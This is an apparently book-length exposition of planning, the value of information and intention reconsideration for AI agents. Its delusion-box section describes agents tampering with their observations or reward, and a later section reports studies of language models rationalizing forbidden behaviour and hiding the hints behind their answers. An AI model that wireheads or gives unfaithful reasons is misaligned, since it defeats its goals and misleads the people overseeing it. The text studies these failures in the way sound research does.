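The blocks puzzle has a fixed number of turns and few kinds of action, so an agent can prove that its plan is the best. Pollock argues that an agent in the real world can't expect to prove this. It can nearly always extend its plans, and its reasoning about them never finishes, so it will never have compared all the alternatives. Planning its whole life at once would not help, because even with only 300 yes-or-no features to consider, it would need an instruction for each of 2³⁰⁰ situations. A master plan made of thirty ten-step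 plans has 300 instructions.

Pollock concludes that the agent should adopt good plans provisionally. When it has to act, it follows the best plan it has found so far, and it switches if it later finds a better one. A planning program should therefore keep improving the master plan indefinitely, rather than search for the best plan and stop when it finds it.

Pollock also suggests, less convincingly, that there may be no best plan because plans could keep getting better without limit. An agent with a finite list of actions and a limited number of steps has only finitely many plans, so at least one must be the best. But the agent still couldn't find it in time, and his conclusion requires only that.

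Herbert Simon proposed in 1955 that people stop searching once they find an option that is good enough, which he called *satisficing*. Some planners work similarly, such as the one by Kushmerick and colleagues, which looks for a plan whose probability of success reaches a threshold. Pollock rejects thresholds. He holds that any plan better than doing nothing is acceptable for now, but that the agent should replace it if a better one turns up, whereas a satisficer would keep the first. He adds in his paper on contingency planning that a threshold set too high rules out every plan, while one set too low lets the agent settle for a needlessly bad one. The agent would already have to know how good the best plan is to set the threshold correctly.

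This is a good objection to a threshold chosen arbitrarily and never changed, but Simon allowed the threshold to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are not. An agent can also set a sensible threshold without knowing which plan is best, as long as it knows roughly how good plans tend to be. Suppose each extra minute of planning lowers the agent's final payoff by 2 points and produces one new plan, whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 points. If the best plan so far is worth x, another minute improves it by (100 − x)²/200 on average. This is more than 2 only while x is below 80, so the agent should act on the first plan worth at least 80.

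If an agent has found a plan worth 30, Pollock's rule allows it to adopt the plan but doesn't specify whether it should start now or think for another minute. Waiting matters most when an action can't be undone. A rover that uses up its only drill bit on the first interesting rock can't drill a better one it finds later.

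## How goals direct inquiry, and where they must not influence belief

The hospital robot could spend all day counting chairs and reading the serial number on every door. An agent often learns which facts matter only once it has part of a plan, as Pollock points out and as the earlier peanut butter sandwich example showed.

Some facts aren't available when an agent makes a plan. Pollock might agree to pick up a friend from the airport on Thursday afternoon before the friend has bought a ticket. A driver crossing an unfamiliar city can choose the roads in advance but has to see the traffic before choosing a lane.

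### How a question becomes a goal

In OSCAR, practical cognition starts an inquiry by posing a *query*, such as "What plan would get the box to the bedside?" Pollock uses the term *ultimate epistemic interests* for the things an agent wants to know in order to act. As in the library example, OSCAR reasons backwards from the query to simpler questions, and forwards from what it perceives and already believes until it can answer them.

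Each rule of inference has a direction. From "P and Q", OSCAR automatically infers both P and Q, which is safe because the conclusions get shorter. Automatically joining separate beliefs with "and" would produce far too many conclusions. An agent with 20 beliefs could join them in more than a million ways, and could then start joining the results. OSCAR therefore uses this rule only backwards, starting from a conclusion it is trying to establish. To find out whether the lift is working and the corridor is clear, it investigates each separately and joins the answers when it has both.

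This method worked well in logic. Geoff Sutcliffe, a founder of a standard library of test problems, chose 212 of them to compare OSCAR with Otter, a leading theorem-proving program. OSCAR was 40 times faster on average. It solved 16 problems that Otter could not, and failed on three that Otter solved. The problems came with all their premises, though, so the comparison didn't test whether OSCAR could find information it lacked.

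When OSCAR can't answer a query by reasoning alone, such as what time it is, it can adopt an *epistemic goal*, which is a goal to find something out. Practical cognition then plans for this goal like any other. The plan may involve what Pollock calls *active perception*, such as turning to the right page of a reference book and looking at the right place on it. The plan may also raise new queries. For example, when the hospital robot can't work out where the box is, it plans to use its scanner, and then needs to know whether the scanner is charged.

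OSCAR keeps its new perceptions, conclusions and interests in a single queue and deals with them in order of priority. Pollock suspected that more important interests should come first, but left the ordering to future experiments. To set priorities sensibly, an agent needs some idea of how valuable an answer would be.

### What evidence is worth

The *value of information* is how much an agent's expected result improves if it learns something before it chooses. Without a scan, the robot opens cupboard A and expects 6. With a free scan, it opens the cupboard the scanner indicates, finds the box 80% of the time, and expects 8. The scan is therefore worth 2. A perfect scanner would let the robot expect 10, so no information about the box's location can be worth more than 4.

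Information has value of this kind only if it could change what the agent does. If the robot were already 90% sure that the box was in A, a reading of "B" would lower this to 69%, and the robot would still open A. The scan would therefore be worth nothing, even though it would change the robot's beliefs. The same is true of looking at the table in Pollock's puzzle with the 300 blocks.

Goals affect how much evidence an agent should collect. If a delivery were worth 1,000 instead of 10, the same scan would be worth up to 200, and the robot would have good reason to scan several times. But each reading should change its beliefs exactly as before.

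In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers an agent's expected value. Let a stand for an action and e for a possible result of looking. An agent that doesn't look has to choose one action to cover every result, so it expects

maxₐ Σₑ P(e) EV(a|e).

An agent that looks first can choose a different action for each result, and expects

Σₑ P(e) maxₐ EV(a|e).

The second figure can't be smaller than the first, because the agent could always look and then do what it would have done without looking. It is larger if some possible result would make a different action better. For the robot, the figures are 6 and 8.

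The proof relies on several conditions:

- Looking must cost nothing, including time, and must not change the situation. If the scanner's beam spoiled the medicine, the robot would do better not to scan.
- The agent must expect to update by Bayes' rule on exactly what it learns.
- It must also expect to choose the best action afterwards. Someone who knows that bad news makes them panic may be right not to open the letter.

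Good's theorem is about the outcome the agent expects on average, so a single scan can still do harm. If the box is in A and the scanner wrongly reads "B", the robot fails where it would otherwise have succeeded.

Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem isn't the platitude it sounds like and may even be false. A small example shows how inexact observation, one of their topics, can cause trouble. A needle points to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. An agent looking from a distance can rule out only positions more than one mark from the true one. If the needle is at 1, the agent rules out 3; if it is at 3, the agent rules out 1; and if it is at 2, the agent rules out nothing.

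Someone now offers the agent a bet that costs 4 and pays 10 if the needle is at 2. Without looking, the agent gives this a probability of one third, so it expects to lose 0.67 on average and refuses. If it looks and the needle is at 1 or 3, it is left with two possible positions, gives 2 a probability of one half, takes the bet and loses 4. If it looks and the needle is at 2, it refuses a bet it would have won. The free look therefore changes its expected result from 0 to a loss of 2.67.

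The agent goes wrong because it ignores what it could infer from having ruled a position out. It can rule out 3 only when the needle is at 1, so if it noticed this, it would know the needle was at 1. A robot can avoid the mistake if it records each camera image and knows how probable each image is for each position. Someone who glances at a distant clock may not be able to, because they may not know exactly what the glance has ruled out.

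Ahmed and Salow think that making your act depend on the answer to a question is better advice than "look before you leap", and that looking is rational only when it is a way to do this. The robot's scan makes its choice of cupboard depend fairly reliably on where the box is, but looking at the needle makes the bet depend on the needle's position in the worst possible way.

### Designing estimation and choice separately

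The robot's stakes don't affect how a reading should change its beliefs, so an engineer might hope to design the part that forms beliefs separately from the part that acts. Control theorists have proved that this approach is optimal for one important class of problems, called *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* control.

Suppose the robot is rolling along a corridor and trying to stay on the centre line. At step t it is a distance xₜ from the line and corrects its position by uₜ. A random disturbance wₜ also pushes it, and its sensor gives a reading yₜ with a random error vₜ:

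xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + wₜ
yₜ = xₜ + vₜ.

These equations are *linear*. The cost of each step is *quadratic*, x² + ru², because being off the line is bad and steering uses energy. The random terms are *Gaussian*, which means that they follow the familiar bell curve. The best controller is then

uₜ = −K x̂ₜ.

Here x̂ is the robot's best estimate of its position, and K, the *gain*, is the fraction of the estimated error that the robot corrects. The estimate comes from a Kalman filter, which applies Bayes' rule to systems like this one. Under the *separation principle*, the noise affects only the estimate, and the penalty on steering affects only K.

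For example, let r be 2, and let the variance of the sensor's error be twice that of the disturbance. Over a long run, the best K is ½, so the filter moves the estimate halfway from its prediction to the new reading. If the robot predicted that it would be 4 cm off the line and its sensor reads 8 cm, it estimates 6 cm and steers back 3 cm. An engineer can change the costs or the sensor separately.

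| Situation | Estimate | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 6 cm | 3 cm |
| Steering costs three times as much | 6 cm | 2 cm |
| Sensor's error variance is three times as large | 5.3 cm | 2.7 cm |

A better estimate still leads to better results. But a controller that has a poor estimate should use it just as it would use a perfect one. The expected squared distance from the line is

E[x²] = x̂² + σ²,

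where σ² is the variance of the error in the estimate. Steering changes the first term but not the second, because the robot knows exactly how far it has moved itself. It can therefore ignore σ² when it chooses a correction. Herbert Simon proved a similar result for economic planning in 1956, and economists call it *certainty equivalence*.

The cupboard problem doesn't have this form. A robot that treated its best guess, that the box is in A, as certain would see no point in scanning. A weaker separation holds in every POMDP, because the belief update doesn't include the rewards. But to choose well, the agent generally needs its whole belief state, not just its best guess.

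### When acting is also a way of learning

Around 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that a controller has to steer a system and may also have to experiment on it to learn how to steer it. He called this *dual control*.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a mechanic crossed the robot's steering wires, which would make it turn the wrong way. The equation is now xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + b uₜ, where b is 1 or −1. We ignore noise and the cost of energy. The robot is 10 cm off the line. Its average estimate of b is 0, so if it treats this estimate as exact, it concludes that steering has no effect.

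Accounting for the uncertainty doesn't help a robot that plans only one step ahead. If it steers by u, its expected squared distance from the line is 100 + u², which is smallest when u is 0. It therefore doesn't steer and stays 10 cm off the line, with a squared distance of 100 at every step.

If it steers by 1 cm instead, it ends up either 9 or 11 cm from the line. The squared distances, 81 and 121, average 101, which is slightly worse than the 100 from doing nothing. But the robot now knows which way the wires run, so it can return to the line at the next step, reducing the squared distance by 100 at every later step compared with doing nothing.

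Separation fails here because the robot's actions change what it will know. Planning over belief states can in principle find the right balance between steering and experimenting, but the calculation is usually far too large, so engineers approximate it. For instance, they add small test movements or a bonus for information, which is similar to the epistemic term in active inference.

Another approximation is to assume that the agent will know everything after its next step. This can work when useful actions are also informative. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) uses it to model a player who looks in boxes for keys to reach a gem. Opening a box shows the player whether it holds a key and gets the player any key inside. The same assumption would mislead the hospital robot, which would wait for free rather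 than pay for a scan because it would expect to learn the box's location anyway.

The player's goal affects its actions in this model but does not appear in its belief update. With b for beliefs, s for the state of the game, a for the action and g for the goal, the two rules are

P(bₜ | sₜ, bₜ₋₁) and P(aₜ | bₜ, g).

A player who wants a different gem may therefore form different beliefs, but only by opening different boxes. When people watched the game and rated statements about what the player believed, their ratings correlated highly with the model's. This suggests that people expect one another to reason roughly this way, though it doesn't show that they actually reason this way.

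### Control over one's own reasoning

An agent can also direct its own thinking. Pollock gives OSCAR a default order for handling questions, because choosing how to think about every question would lead to a regress, just as choosing every belief would. People can override their defaults, as when a student does the easy exam problems first. Experienced mathematicians know which approach to try, and an equally bright first-year student may fail without this knowledge. Pollock would give OSCAR the same ability by letting it reorder its queue.

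He would also let an agent reject a conclusion without knowing what is wrong with it. Mathematicians sometimes "prove" a result that doesn't seem right and put it aside until they find the mistake. In OSCAR, the agent could similarly refuse to mark a conclusion as undefeated.

Pollock argues that an agent should not be able to believe something because it wants to. If it could, he writes, "it could just believe that its goals are satisfied" without doing anything to achieve them. The hospital robot would believe the box was at the bedside and stop working.

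Choosing what to think about can have a similar effect. Pollock describes a scholar who notices a possible problem with a cherished theory and is tempted to think about something else. Sometimes an agent should drop one question for another, for example when a hungry tiger is stalking it. Pollock says it isn't obvious how to allow this without also allowing the scholar to avoid the problem.

The value of information helps distinguish someone who puts off thinking about a theory because a tiger is nearby from a scholar who avoids checking a theory because the answer may be unwelcome. The tiger makes it dangerous to think about the theory now. But in Good's theorem, the chance of an unwelcome answer never makes free evidence worth less. Scholars who would do different research if they learned their theory was false have a reason to find out. Still, estimating the value of an answer also takes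 effort, and an agent's estimate could be biased.

The ability to set conclusions aside needs even more care. An OSCAR agent that could reject any defeater it disliked could keep any belief for which it had at least one argument, so it would have little need for the ability to believe at will.

### The delusion box

An agent might also satisfy itself by interfering with its senses. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a *delusion box* between an agent and the world, which the agent can program to replace whatever the world sends with anything it likes. They consider four idealised agents based on AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every environment a computer program could produce and that no real computer could run exactly. They then ask what happens if the world can also alter or delete the agent's code.

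| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box | If the world can alter its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward that arrives with its observations | Sets the reward to the maximum | Acts like an agent that only wants to survive |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet its goal, the sooner the better | Shows itself those observations | May find safety first and then use the box |
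| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Shows itself something predictable | Also comes to resemble a survival agent |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Avoids using it consistently | Still explores, but more timidly |

The reinforcement-learning agent will use the box even if it isn't sure that the box exists, as long as it is confident enough. Let P be the probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward the agent expects without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes that the agent would get the maximum reward if there were no box. The agent will therefore use the box if P is greater than 1/(2 − r̄). For example, if the agent expects half the maximum reward without using the box, it will use the box if P is greater than 2/3.

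The goal-seeking agent may need much less evidence that the box exists before using it, because in Ring and Orseau's set-up the goal loses half its value with each step of delay. If reaching the real goal takes ten steps and faking the right observation takes one, the agent will use the box whenever it thinks there is more than a 1 in 512 chance that the box exists.

The knowledge-seeking agent is different because it learns nothing about the world from a box that shows only what the agent programmed it to show. Ring and Orseau think it is the only one of the four that behaves as its designers intended. But it would make a poor hospital robot, because delivering medicine is not its goal.

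Ring and Orseau support most of these results with arguments, not formal proofs. The word "delusion" is slightly misleading, because none of these agents lets its goals distort how it updates its beliefs. The reinforcement-learning agent uses the box because it correctly believes that the box will raise its reward, and it can still receive accurate information about everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents do blind themselves, but only after correctly working out that this will get them what they value. The fault is in the agents' goals, which refer to what they observe rather than to what happens in the world.

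*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* therefore favours goals that refer to the agent's model of the world. The goal "the camera shows the box at the bedside" would become "according to my model, the box is at the bedside". If the robot's model correctly predicts that covering the camera with a photograph won't move the box, the robot has no reason to cover it. The paper concedes that this requires an accurate model. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

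A robot with such a goal might also consider editing its model so that the model represents the box as being at the bedside. If it judges this plan by its present model, it will predict that the box will stay in the cupboard, and so it will have no reason to make the edit. It would count the same plan as a complete success if it used the edited model instead. Defining goals in terms of a model therefore works only if the agent judges its plans by what it believes now.

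### Motivated reasoning in language models

People often reason towards the conclusion they want, which psychologists call *motivated reasoning*. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) models this as a distortion of Bayes' rule. The agent multiplies the likelihood P(s|ω) of a signal s in each state ω by a factor f(U(ω)), which depends on how good that state would be for the agent.

Suppose the hospital robot hopes that the box is in A, because A is nearer, and so gives A three times its proper weight. Its credence in A is then 0.95 after the reading "A" and still 0.53 after the reading "B". The robot therefore opens A whatever the scanner reads, and its true chance of success falls from 80% to 60%, the same as it would be without the scan.

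The same distortion makes the agent trust a source more when it likes the source's answer. Suppose there is an even chance that the scanner is broken and gives random readings. An unbiased robot would be 53% sure that the scanner works after reading "A", and 47% sure after reading "B". The biased robot would be 58% sure after "A" and 38% sure after "B".

Researchers have looked for something similar in language models, but they don't all mean the same thing by "motivated". *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) uses the term for reasoning that protects an agent's existing beliefs. Yang gave four AI agents artificial health records for 20,000 people and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The data were the same whether the exposure was alcohol or COVID-19 vaccination. All four agents had already rated alcohol as a much more likely cause than vaccination.

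In one version of the data, the exposure was harmful. The right analysis showed this, but adjusting for events after the exposure hid some or all of the harm. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred an analysis with this flaw in 6% of the alcohol runs and 66% of the vaccine runs. GLM-5.2 did so in 40% and 72%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 0% and 8%. GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

An agent might reach different conclusions about alcohol and vaccines while reasoning well, since it should require more evidence for a less likely claim. Yang therefore made another version in which the exposure was harmless and the flawed analysis created a false sign of harm. GLM-5.2 now preferred the flawed analysis in 20% of the alcohol runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 12%, while neither preferred it in any of the vaccine runs. Their preference would not have reversed if they had simply thought that vaccine data needed a different adjustment.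 Claude Opus 4.8 never preferred the flawed analysis in this version, so the evidence is uneven, and Yang calls it suggestive.

Some of the agents also did more work when the right analysis gave an answer they did not expect. In the version with real harm, Claude Opus 4.8 ran an average of 4.5 further commands after finding the right analysis in the vaccine runs, compared with 1.1 in the alcohol runs. Checking a surprising result more carefully is often sensible, but it becomes a problem when an agent also stops at the first answer it likes and forgets how it got there.

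For example, suppose the robot scans up to five times, stops at the first "A", and remembers only that reading. It will be 86% sure that the box is in A. But even if the box is in B, five independent scans will produce at least one "A" 67% of the time, so the robot should be only 69% sure. If it takes every reading into account, stopping early does no harm. After reading "B", "B" and "A", it will correctly be 27% sure that the box is in A.

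In the version with real harm, GLM-5.2 blamed alcohol 88 percentage points more often than vaccination. The gap fell to 54 points when Yang specified which effect to estimate and pointed out which measurements came after the exposure. GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions depended much less on the description, apparently because it often chose a rule for the analysis and kept to it whatever the results were. Keeping to a rule in this way is a simple safeguard for any agent, as long as the rule is a good one.

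Training can give a model something closer to a motive. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) rewarded versions of a small model for behaviour that its later instructions would forbid. In all five settings, the model increasingly invented justifications for continuing that behaviour.

A model's choice may also come before its written reasons. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a note that an expert had chosen answer A. The models often switched to the suggested answer and explained it without mentioning the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin could predict these switches from a model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning, about as well as another language model could after reading all of the reasoning. Following an expert's suggestion can be reasonable, but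 the models gave other reasons for their answers.

The evidence is weaker when models are given no goal or hint. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four studies of political opinion with ten mostly small models and found that the models didn't respond as people had. Several models declined to answer so often that Pate and colleagues left them out of some comparisons. The result is not very surprising, because the original studies relied partly on people's loyalty to a political party, and the models had not been assigned a party.

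Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, report that 14 of 16 models were too optimistic. They asked each model, in separate questions, for the probability that something would succeed and the probability that it would fail. They then added the two percentages, subtracted 100, and counted a positive score as optimism. But a model scores +10 whether it answers 70% for success and 40% for failure or the reverse. The scores show that the models' probabilities were inconsistent, but not that the models were biased towards expecting success.

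Other researchers have given models a role or a goal and studied what they write. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) found that models summarising cases selected material that favoured the legal role they had been given. In *JANUS* (2026), assigned goals affected how models arranged and presented the evidence more than which facts they included. Such writing could easily mislead a reader, but a lawyer can write a one-sided summary without believing it, and perhaps a language model can too.

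## Committing to a plan, carrying it out and reconsidering it

The hospital robot has adopted a plan to fetch the key and deliver the medicine. On the way to the key, it passes a trolley that needs moving, a porter asks for help with some linen, and a lift breaks down. The robot might never reach the key if it reconsidered what to do each time, but without ever reconsidering, it could spend all morning on a delivery that a doctor has cancelled.

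### Why an intention is more than a belief and a desire

Bratman's theory of intention is about how agents with limited time handle this problem. Consider again the woman who wants to see her friend in the next town. Once she intends to catch the ten past nine train, several things change:

- She has a problem about means, because she must work out how to get to the station in time.
- She can ignore options that conflict with the train, such as breakfast with a neighbour at nine.
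- She treats the question of whether to go as settled, and reopens it only for a good reason, such as a strike.

She can also rely on the intention when she makes other plans, for example by agreeing to meet someone else in the town that afternoon. A desire alone has none of these effects. She can want both to catch the train and to stay in bed, but she can't sensibly intend both.

The difference is clearest when two options are tied. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between two equally likely cupboards and settles on A, its evidence and desires stay the same, but it now needs a route to A and can stop thinking about B.

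Some philosophers reply that an intention is still a combination of beliefs and desires. After the toss, for instance, the robot may also believe that it is going to open A. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (2024), Cariani argues that engineers don't have to settle this dispute. Even if intentions consist of beliefs and desires, they function differently from other desires, so it makes sense to give them a separate place in a design.

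### How existing plans narrow the options

Bratman developed such a design with the AI researchers David Israel and Martha Pollack in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988). The paper starts from the fact that thinking takes time. The longer an agent deliberates, the more likely it is that the world will change and invalidate the assumptions behind its reasoning. Most planning programs of the time assumed that nothing would change while they planned. In the new design, the agent's existing plans reduce the amount of thinking it has to do.

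The agent stores its beliefs, its desires, the plans it has adopted and a library of recipes for achieving things. Five components work on these:

- The *means-end reasoner* looks for ways to complete unfinished plans. If the robot intends to fetch the key from the floor above, it might suggest the lift or the ramp.
- The *opportunity analyser* suggests options in response to changes in the environment. When the robot notices the trolley, moving it becomes an option.
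- The *compatibility filter* removes options that conflict with existing plans. If moving the trolley would make the delivery late, the robot doesn't consider it any further.
- The *filter override* runs alongside the filter and picks out conflicting options that deserve attention anyway, such as a call to help a patient who has fallen.
- *Deliberation* compares the remaining options and turns the best one into an intention.

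Triggering the override only reopens the question. The robot may still decide to keep its original plan.

Filtering saves time only if it takes much less work than deliberation. For example, the filter could check only whether two activities overlap in time. Such a simple test will sometimes let through an option that conflicts with a plan, or block one that doesn't. The override can't be perfect either. Cariani points out that if it let through only the options that deliberation would choose, the agent would have no need to deliberate.

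Bratman and colleagues illustrate the possible mistakes with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie brings a new picture tube to replace the one in a faulty display.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Does this pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Yes |
| Repairing the old tube would be slightly better | Reconsiders, and repairs it | No, the thinking costs more than it gains |
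| The old tube is repairable but will soon fail again | Reconsiders, and replaces it anyway | No |
| A spare tube on site is worse than the new one | Carries on | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing them is easy | Carries on | No |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would delay important work | Carries on | Yes |

Bratman and colleagues call an agent *cautious* when it reconsiders and *bold* when it carries on. In the last row, Rosie is right to carry on even though it uses the worse tube, because the difference between the tubes was too small to justify finding out which was better. A designer can't adjust the override to get every row right, because making Rosie less willing to reconsider avoids some wasted thinking but also makes it miss more good opportunities. The best setting depends on the job. Rosie should usually consider an alternative to using a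 tube if tubes are expensive, and should usually fit the one it brought if tubes are much alike.

### Leaving plans unfinished

An agent that rarely reconsiders its plans should avoid deciding too much in advance. It doesn't know enough about the future to choose every detail well, and many of its early choices would go to waste. Its plans can instead leave out whole periods of time, or specify an end without the means. For example, someone may decide to buy a book today and leave the route to the shop and the method of payment until later.

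Unfinished plans are also easier to combine. A plan to spend all one's cash on lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan just to buy the book, because one can pay by card. The agent must still fill in each part of a plan before carrying that part out, and this is when the means-end reasoner must run.

*Hierarchical planning* is the usual technique for producing plans of this kind. The planner first chooses a few large steps, such as "get the key" and "open the cupboard", and later breaks each into smaller ones. Earl Sacerdoti's NOAH, from the 1970s, was an early example. Bratman and colleagues note that NOAH and similar planners used unfinished plans only as a stage in building complete ones. Bratman's group wanted agents to start acting on a plan while it was still unfinished, as PRS did.

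Hierarchical planning can greatly reduce search. If a plan has 12 small steps with three options for each, there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible plans. Suppose the planner instead chooses four large steps first, again with three options each, and then breaks each into three small ones. It has 3⁴ = 81 outlines to consider and then 4 × 3³ = 108 ways of filling in the one it chose, or 189 possibilities in all.

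This works only if the agent can fill in each large step without disturbing the others. The robot solved the earlier problem of its full gripper by adding one step, but in a worse case it would have to choose another outline, possibly after starting to carry out the first.

### The belief-desire-intention loop

Programmers usually run a belief-desire-intention agent as a loop. Its parts vary from one system to another, but Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, list the common ones. In a basic version, the agent repeats these steps:

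1. Observe the environment and update its beliefs.
2. Work out its options, given its beliefs and current intentions.
3. Choose which options to adopt as intentions, and which intentions to keep.
4. Choose an action that carries out an intention, and perform it.

The agent also needs a rule for dropping intentions. A *blindly committed* agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A *single-minded* agent also gives up when it believes success is impossible, and an *open-minded* one gives up when it no longer has the goal. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff distinguished these rules in 1991. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a similar idea from Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, who defined intention in terms of goals that persist until the agent believes it has achieved them or can't achieve them.

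A blindly committed robot would keep looking for a medicine box that someone had destroyed. A single-minded one would stop looking, but it would still deliver medicine after the doctor cancelled the prescription. Open-minded commitment avoids both mistakes and fits the earlier account of subgoals, in which an agent drops a subgoal when it no longer holds the goal or belief behind it.

None of these rules specifies what the agent should do when its plan could still work but a better option has appeared, or how often it should check. An agent that runs all four steps before every movement may spend most of its time on the second and third.

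### Experiments in Tileworld

Pollack and Marc Ringuette built Tileworld, a simulated world for measuring the effects of commitment. An agent moves around a grid and scores points by pushing tiles into holes, while holes, tiles and obstacles appear and disappear. The agent has to decide whether to continue towards the hole it has chosen or consider a new one.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff used a simpler version without tiles, in which the agent scores by reaching a hole. They compared a cautious agent that replanned after every step, a moderate one that replanned after four steps, and a bold one that finished its current plan before replanning. They also varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took.

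The bold agent did best when the world changed slowly or planning took a long time, while the cautious agent did best when the world changed fast and planning was quick. Much of this difference comes from the share of time each agent spends planning. If making a plan takes as long as four steps, an agent that replans after every step spends 80% of its time planning, while one that replans after four steps spends 50%. If planning takes only as long as one step, the figures fall to 50% and 20%.

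The bold agent's main weakness was walking all the way to a hole that had already vanished. Kinny and Georgeff then had agents replan whenever their target disappeared. This simple check removed much of the disadvantage of being bold without requiring constant replanning. Strong commitment combined with replanning after relevant events worked best.

*Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* describes a larger experiment in a richer Tileworld. The agent also needed fuel and earned more for matching a tile's shape to the hole, so it had more to deliberate about. Pollack and her colleagues tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination, or 7,854 trials in all. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks of the simulated clock.

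More committed agents tended to score higher. The gap between the most and least committed agents was largest when the world changed at a moderate rate, though Pollack calls it "not enormous". The gap was not statistically significant at the slowest or fastest rate. In the slowest world, agents usually had enough time both to think and to act, and scores varied a lot from trial to trial. In the fastest world, every agent did badly.

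Pollack explains the peak by two effects that grow as the world speeds up. New options appear more often and leave less time to respond, so ignoring most of them saves more. But the agent also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so it loses more each time it ignores a good option.

Commitment never did significant harm in Pollack's experiment, but Kinny and Georgeff had found conditions in which a cautious agent did better than a bold one. This is most likely because the agents were committed in different ways. Pollack's agent filtered out new options unless they were important enough to trigger the override, while Kinny and Georgeff's bold agent at first ignored everything until it finished its plan.

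Calculating the best action for every situation in advance is feasible only in tiny worlds. Simari and Parsons count the states of the simplified Tileworld. On an n × n grid, the agent can be in any of n² places, and each square either has a hole or doesn't, which gives n² × 2^(n²) states. A 3 × 3 grid has 4,608 states, and a 10 × 10 grid has about 10³². They therefore tested approximations, such as planning as if only the nearest few holes existed. These did better than a belief-desire-intention agent on a 7 × 7 grid but worse on a 20 × 20 grid.

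### What another minute of thinking is worth

An agent could also decide whether to reconsider by estimating how much it would gain. Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating a computation as an action with a value of its own. In simplified form,

value of computation = E[value of the action chosen after thinking] − value of the action the agent would take now − cost of the delay.

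The agent should think further if the result is positive. This applies the value of information to the agent's own reasoning, with the difference that thinking always takes time. The earlier rule of acting on the first plan worth at least 80 is an example.

Suppose the robot's current plan is worth 8, and spending a minute looking for a better one reduces the value by 0.5. If there is a 10% chance of finding a plan worth 11, the expected gain is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, which is less than 0.5, so the robot should carry on. If a porter then mentions a new shortcut and the chance rises to 40%, the expected gain is 1.2, so the robot should stop and look for a better plan.

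Working out the value of thinking also takes thought, and an agent that always did this exactly would never start. Russell and Wefald therefore used estimates. One of these estimates assumes that the agent will act straight after the next step of thinking. This can make a step look worthless when it is useful only in combination with others.

Martijn Schut and colleagues applied a similar idea to Tileworld. In one of their methods, as Cariani describes it, the agent divides its average distance from the squares of the grid by the number of holes that have appeared since it last deliberated. If the result is greater than the number of steps left to its chosen hole, it carries on. For example, with three steps left and an average distance of eight, the agent carries on after two new holes appear (8/2 = 4) but reconsiders after four (8/4 = 2).

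Cariani doubts that these numbers measure the value of anything. They leave out how many points the holes are worth and how close the new holes are. Cariani also objects to describing such a rule as reasoning about reasoning, since the agent just runs a quick test on its surroundings. That objection seems right, but a crude test can still be useful, as replanning when a target disappears was.

Cariani's own proposal is a more general test of this kind. Several features make an option attractive, and the agent can see some of them at almost no cost. It should reconsider when an alternative is much better than its current intention on at least one such feature:

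dᵢ(alternative) − dᵢ(current) > τᵢ.

Here dᵢ measures how good an option is on feature i, and τᵢ is the threshold for that feature. Pollack and Ringuette had applied a similar rule to the number of points each hole was worth. Cariani extends it to any feature the agent can easily check, and compares only options that answer the same question, such as which hole to fill next.

Suppose the robot is heading for a delivery worth 10 that is 40 metres away. Its thresholds are 15 for value and 30 metres for distance. A request for urgent medicine worth 50 makes it reconsider. If it learns that someone else has already made its delivery, the value of its current intention falls to 0, and any other delivery worth more than 15 will make it reconsider.

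The test ignores a delivery worth 20 that is 20 metres away. That delivery is better in both value and distance, but neither improvement is large enough. The test also makes the robot stop for the delivery worth 50, even if it turns out to be much too far away. A test that takes little computation will make some mistakes of both kinds. A larger problem is that Cariani doesn't explain how to set the thresholds and hasn't yet compared the proposal with its rivals in simulations.

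### How often language-model agents should replan

In an agent built on a language model, an intention is often just a written plan included in the model's input before each action, or a queue of commands. The model can easily write a new plan at every step, and one popular method, ReAct, has it reason before every action. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) tested whether planning this often helps. They gave Llama-3.3-70B different instructions about when to plan while it played Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools.

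| Agent | Average reward | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| 70B model, never plans | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B model, plans every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B model, plans at every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| Trained 8B model, chooses when to plan | 0.387 | 1,714 |

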